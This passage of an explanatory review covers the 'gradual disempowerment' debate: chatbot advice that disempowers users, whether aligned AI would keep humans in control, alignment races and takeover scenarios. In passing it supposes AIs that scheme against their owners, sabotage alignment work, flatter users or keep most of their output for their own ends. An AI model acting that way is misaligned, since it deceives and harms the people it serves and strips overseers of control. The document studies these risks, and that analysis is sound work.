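| Value judgements | Claude rules that a partner is "toxic" and the user accepts it | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Claude scripts a break-up message and the user sends it | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

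These rates are low, but chatbots have many users. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day. The risk also varies by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

The figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The screening step missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell what most people did afterwards, and they think their estimates of actual harm are probably too low. All the data come from one company's product, and other chatbots may do better or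 worse.

Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The potential for harm rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June. This may reflect changes in Claude, but people could also have become more willing to confide in it, or different people could have been leaving ratings. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with at least moderate potential for harm. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

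This matters because companies use human ratings to train chatbots. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people will prefer, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither reduced the share of disempowering answers from Claude nor increased it much. This modestly supports the concern about culture raised in the paper, that what people like and what serves them can diverge without anyone intending it.

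The study is much weaker evidence about the loss of influence over society. A translator who understands that AI has taken their job, and who acts on their own values in looking for another, is not situationally disempowered. Sharma and colleagues connect the two ideas through teams of people and AI, which will probably compete with unaided people before fully autonomous AIs do. If these teams' work is cheaper or better but reflects their members' values less faithfully, it could crowd out work that reflects those values more faithfully. The study doesn't test whether this is happening.

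*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a more formal measure of what a person loses by relying on an AI adviser:

*Disempowerment at time t* = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(with the adviser at time *t*)]

*V* is how well things go by the person's original goals, and E means the expected value. If someone could have achieved 10 alone and can now expect 7, their disempowerment is 3. A benevolent adviser lowers this number. Under the paper's assumptions, the person can secure less by ignoring the adviser as its influence grows, and an outside cap on that influence would limit this part of the loss. This is a theoretical reason to cap the influence of AI advisers, at least for individuals. But the model assumes that the person's goals stay the same, and the paper leaves for future work the case in which the adviser changes them. If Kulveit is right that culture largely creates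 what people want, a measure of cultural disempowerment would most need to cover that case.

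## Whether aligned AI would keep people in control

Several critics think that if developers could build AI systems that reliably served the people they worked for, those people could use them to protect their own interests, which would prevent most of what the paper describes. The authors don't think this would be enough, and they argued about it at length with critics in the LessWrong comments.

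### The case that alignment is enough

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the fullest case that aligned AI would keep people in control. He assumes *single-single alignment*, which means that one AI reliably does what one person or organisation intends. He also assumes a low *alignment tax*, the extra cost or delay of using an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one. If the tax were high, people who insisted on aligned AI would lose out to people who didn't.

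1. People start out owning the capital and holding the offices that control companies and governments.
2. Aligned AIs can represent each person's interests well and very cheaply.
3. If an unaligned AI or a ruthless rival has a good strategy for gaining influence, an aligned AI can use the same strategy for its owner. This is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which Paul Christiano had examined earlier. People who save their wealth should therefore keep roughly the share of influence they began with.
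4. If a change in how a company or country is run would cost its leaders their power, their AIs will warn them, and they will do something else.

None of this requires people to cooperate. Shareholders who care only about their own power will vote against giving it away.

Greenblatt claims only that some humans would still be in control. He thinks that even then, industry could grow until its heat boils the oceans, many people could die in conflicts, and wealth could become extremely unequal.

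People could still lose some influence to those who care more about having it. In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on shaping the long-term future, while people spend only a tenth of their 99%. The AI would then have about 9% of the influence over that future. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss that a majority could partly reverse by taxing savers. Davidson noticed a different exception: nobody can copy the strategy of winning a majority vote. If a vote decides how to use some resource, a minority with excellent AIs may get nothing.

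### Races, institutions and bad listeners

One author called it an obvious objection that aligned AI would keep people in control, and said the paper hadn't directly addressed it. Duvenaud conceded that alignment might be enough, but he had doubts because of races to the bottom, in which everyone does something harmful because their competitors will. People may be fine if escaping such a race takes little sacrifice, but if it takes a lot, they might knowingly stay in it.

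Suppose that several small states are in an arms race and each has a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement, but they might also compete to make threats that nobody can withdraw. A state with a weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated deal for fear of eventually losing power. Nobody knows whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at once. Greenblatt answered that contests of this kind mostly waste resources or move power from some people to others, and that they would have to waste a large fraction of everything people own to disempower everyone.

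The authors' side also offered an analogy with monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human advocates who see the danger, but the advocates earn less than humans who work for themselves, and their influence dwindles. The city taxes the forest and bids for the land until even monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. The analogy vividly illustrates how a group could lose despite good representation. But it depends on the city having many residents who don't work for any monkey, whereas Greenblatt's argument assumes that all the AIs work for people.

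Kulveit doubts that aligned AI would keep people in control. Companies and governments develop and deploy most AI, so it may end up serving them, and he thinks they serve people much less well than they seem to. He also doesn't expect the people at the top to correct this. In his view, chief executives and prime ministers spend much of their effort on what the institution needs, such as growth, and get status and money in return. He imagines someone asking an AI about gradual disempowerment. The AI confirms that the government needs massive reform, explains that its overseers won't let it help with anything that might destabilise the state, and offers mental health advice.

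Current training methods give this some support. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) describes alignment procedures that build a company's or a country's policies into a model, and cites tests in which some Chinese models refused politically sensitive requests. Such a model may be an excellent assistant on most subjects, but its user couldn't rely on it to represent them politically.

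Greenblatt agreed that people would be in trouble if every AI served something like the mission of a non-profit. But he didn't expect the people who run organisations to hand their authority to such an AI, because that would be an obviously bad deal for them. He and Kulveit could both be right, since Greenblatt describes what would happen if people had AIs that answered to them, and Kulveit doubts that they will. More reliable AI wouldn't resolve this, because even a perfectly reliable AI has to answer to somebody when its user, its developer and the state disagree.

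Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, could see both sides, but worried about people who don't want good advice. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would be bad for Venezuela. He didn't ask or didn't listen, and he might have ignored an AI too. Byrnes also mentions the American officials who restricted COVID testing early in the pandemic. They didn't need an AI to know that this was a bad idea. But officials tend to ask what the standard procedure is, or which decision is least likely to embarrass them, and an AI could answer those questions perfectly.

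Developers could instead build AIs that favour the preferences people would endorse after careful thought. Byrnes sees three difficulties. People who aren't yet wise would decide whether to buy such an AI, and many might choose one that flatters them. Working out which preferences an AI should favour is a hard philosophical problem. An AI designed to make its users wiser is also manipulating them to some extent, so it is unclear whether they are still in control.

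Another commenter defended strategy-stealing by comparing people who ignore their AIs' good advice to people who don't save. They would lose influence, but those who took the advice would keep theirs. If only 1% of people listened, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold, but it would fall only once. The reply was that some problems require nearly everyone to listen. If half of the world's decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to stop a race to weaken AI oversight, and the other half think the treaty is stupid, the race continues. The logic seems right to me, and it means that strategy-stealing is much better at protecting people's wealth than at securing agreements that need nearly everyone's support.

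Mowshowitz thinks disempowerment is the default outcome even after developers have solved alignment, but he sees some promise in asking an aligned AI how to prevent it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he calls this a much better plan than asking an AI to solve alignment, because people would already have an AI they could trust. He wouldn't want it to be the main plan, since by then people may have done things they can't undo, such as making extremely capable AI available to everyone.

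### Two competing teams

David Krueger, another author, reduced the disagreement to a contest between two teams of humans and AIs. Humans are in charge of both teams at the start, and whichever team has more power at the end of a week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same, but adds that its humans must stay in charge. Krueger predicts that Team A will survive, but its humans will no longer be in power.

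Much of B's handicap comes from having to be sure that its AI is trustworthy. Krueger expects this to be very expensive to establish, even when it is true. An obedient AI might tell its owners that it can build a successor that will win the contest but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and they might accept. If they took that gamble seven times, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 48%.

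Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive. He also thought that people could stay in charge without supervising every decision, as long as they ultimately decided how to spend the profits. In his version, team B therefore tells its AI to gain as much power as it can for the team's humans. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. Greenblatt still assumes that the winner takes everything, to be generous to Krueger.

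| | Chance that B finishes ahead | Chance that B's AI is aligned | Chance that B's humans win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment already solved | Nearly 3/6 | 1 | Nearly 1/2 |
| B spends a month on safety | 2/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

If alignment is already solved, B's only extra burden is the tiny one of keeping its humans alive. If B has to spend a month on safety, it finishes ahead only if it started more than a month ahead, which covers two of the six months in the range. B's chance then falls to a third of what it was. Greenblatt made up these numbers, but they illustrate how even a short delay could greatly reduce B's chance of winning a close race.

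He said the key question is whether the alignment tax falls on B once or continually. Suppose the teams start at the same size and A doubles every year. If safety takes a tenth of B's resources once, B stays at 90% of A's size indefinitely. If safety instead slows B's growth to 90% a year, B falls to half of A's size in about 14 years and to a tenth in about 45.

Davidson gives a reason to expect that aligning AI would take extra effort only once. People could set millions of AIs to work on alignment, each thinking a hundred times faster than a human. If those AIs were aligned enough to make progress, they could build better-aligned successors, and so on. If they weren't, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. So a world where AI stays slightly misaligned for decades may be unstable. But Davidson also allows that alignment could get harder as AIs become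 more intelligent and their work more complex, in which case the extra effort would be needed again and again. Experience so far is a poor guide, because it comes from AIs whose work people can still partly check.

One commenter imagined a company that spends $10,000 a month on one person and five AI workers competing with one that spends the same on ten AI workers. Investors would prefer the second. Greenblatt accepted that people might soon be out of work, but the all-AI company can still have human owners, who could easily afford to keep everyone else alive. He put the cost of feeding humanity at around 1% of GDP. That looks low, since farming alone accounts for about 4% of world output. Either figure would be small in a much larger economy, but the owners might not choose to pay it.

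### What would have to go wrong

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, listed three conditions that he expects to hold and that would make the paper's scenario much less likely.

- **Basic honesty.** Developers who want to can stop their AIs from telling blatant lies or tampering with measurements. Roger was not very confident of this. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that AIs able to replace people would scheme against them.
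- **No strong AI rights.** No powerful society gives AIs rights like those of humans, especially property rights, until it is fairly confident that they share human values.
- **No hot global war.** Nobody ends up in a conflict in which risking humanity's destruction looks like a good idea.

If these conditions hold, owners will know what their AIs are doing, and politicians will be able to change a system that is causing obvious harm. Roger agreed that the feedback loops the paper describes would make it hard to restore a condition once it had failed. But such a failure would be disastrous for many other reasons, so he thought it might be better to work on the conditions directly.

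Douglas mostly agreed with Roger about the conditions, but could imagine serious disempowerment without any of them failing completely. He has little idea what the companies he holds shares in are doing, and he suspects that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in theirs. Some politicians already leave harmful systems in place. He expected the condition on AI rights to matter most and to fail first. He was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it could make a sudden takeover more likely, much as races between developers do.

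Roger replied that shareholders' ignorance doesn't stop companies from making money for them. He asked for a story, even a caricature, in which every step was plausible and AIs ended up in control instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. He also asked why, if people were starving while the state built gold statues of AI gods, a politician wouldn't win by promising to stop.

Davidson offers the closest thing to such a story while trying to make the best case for a view he doubts. In it, anyone who wants to compete has to use AIs that keep more than 99% of what they produce for their own purposes and pass on the rest. People get used to this and ask who they are to judge if an AI wants to make paperclips. The story is coherent, but its AIs are misaligned, so it doesn't address Greenblatt's point.

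Mowshowitz would add a seventh claim to the paper's six, that AIs will increasingly act on their own, outside any owner's real control. He thinks many people will deliberately give up control of them, and that those who insist on keeping it will lose to those who don't. But as Davidson argued about capital, owners can let an AI act on its own and still keep what it earns.

### A few people in charge

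Roger and Davidson both think it more likely that a few people will gain most of the power, or that misaligned AI will take it. Davidson guesses that either outcome is about ten times more likely than all humans losing power to well-aligned AI. He says that even in fierce competition, leaders could retreat to a bunker while their AIs fought, and later take control of whatever the AIs had won.

He does credit the paper with describing an unusual route to concentrated power, in which nobody has to plan a coup. The people who own and control AI only have to let markets and politics run their course, and everyone else loses influence. Duvenaud thinks that in slow-moving cases a power grab becomes hard to tell from an effort to keep up with competitors, and asks whether starting a company or a political party would count as one. He imagines a government that uses a slightly superhuman AI internally.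 Factions argue over whether the AI should care about world peace or domestic interests, and keep editing its instructions. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone outside that structure is permanently marginalised.

For most people, these outcomes might look the same for a long time. They would lose their wages and leverage, and depend on the goodwill of whoever was left in charge. Greenblatt said the typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring. But the remedies differ: a ban on AIs owning property would do nothing about a small group of people whose AIs were perfectly loyal to them, while limits on what any one group could order an AI to do might help.

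It is also uncertain whether a small ruling group would be secure. If several rulers remained, one who spent heavily on citizens might fall behind one who spent only on power. This is the same contest Krueger describes, but between countries instead of teams. Greenblatt would presumably give the same reply, that looking after people is cheap. That is more convincing if looking after people means feeding them than if it means maintaining today's standard of living, which would cost roughly all of today's GDP.

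### From lost influence to catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible" and that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. They reason that people usually win back lost power by withholding something others need, and in this scenario they would have nothing left to withhold.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when everyone dies from the earlier moment when people can no longer avoid it. He quotes the AI researcher davidad, who in early 2025 estimated that extinction was 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only 1 to 5 years away. Mowshowitz thought that point might already have passed. He gives no test for recognising it, so such dates are very hard to check.

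Whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe depends partly on who or what takes over. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thought it would be fine if a better and smarter system replaced people. Another thought disempowerment wouldn't be existential by itself, because some humans would still be in control and humanity could fulfil its potential even if most people had no part in it. This is a possible but strained reading of the usual definition of existential catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a world run forever by one immortal dictator might not count as a catastrophe, depending largely on what the dictator wanted.

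Davidson makes a better case for a benign handover. He argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If AI were well aligned, he says, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Mowshowitz accepts that a handover needn't mean doom, but he has yet to see a proposal with much chance of avoiding human extinction. He thinks the odds are especially bad if people lose control by accident.

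These views differ less than they seem to, because Davidson's argument requires strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned. In the paper's scenario, people hand over one role after another without waiting for such evidence, because each step saves money or wins a contest. Davidson's argument is therefore a reason not to ban all handovers, but it provides little reassurance about the handover the paper describes.

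If keeping people alive takes few resources, they would go extinct only if those in control were indifferent to them, or if competition were so intense that even those few resources mattered. Either is possible, but neither follows from people having lost their influence.

### Would people put up with it?

All this assumes that people don't stop the process. In August 2026, Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticised the paper for describing a society that slides towards disaster with little opposition. He argues that the paper and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating risks include only feedback that makes matters worse. In practice, people notice what a technology is doing to them, decide what it means and organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks that workers displaced by AI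 may be better placed to organise because many of them are highly skilled.

He also doubts the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy. Even within one country, people may split into those whose livelihoods depend on AI and those who have lost theirs to it. Some will grow attached to AI companions, and others will resent being managed by machines.

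Jedlička's main proposal is to distinguish the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI development accelerates rapidly, from what he calls a *social singularity*, a sudden change in society that happens because people expect the technological one. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could lead people to restrict it and so prevent the takeover.

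This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment would be smooth, worldwide and inevitable, but it is weaker against the paper's account of leverage. The machine-breakers failed to stop the machines from spreading. The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which Jedlička also mentions, did win limits on the use of AI, but the studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and his co-authors are right, later strikes will have less force, and governments with automated police will have less to fear from riots. Jedlička notes that Kulveit's team expects AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a revolution, but he doesn't show that those forces would fail.

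He writes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.
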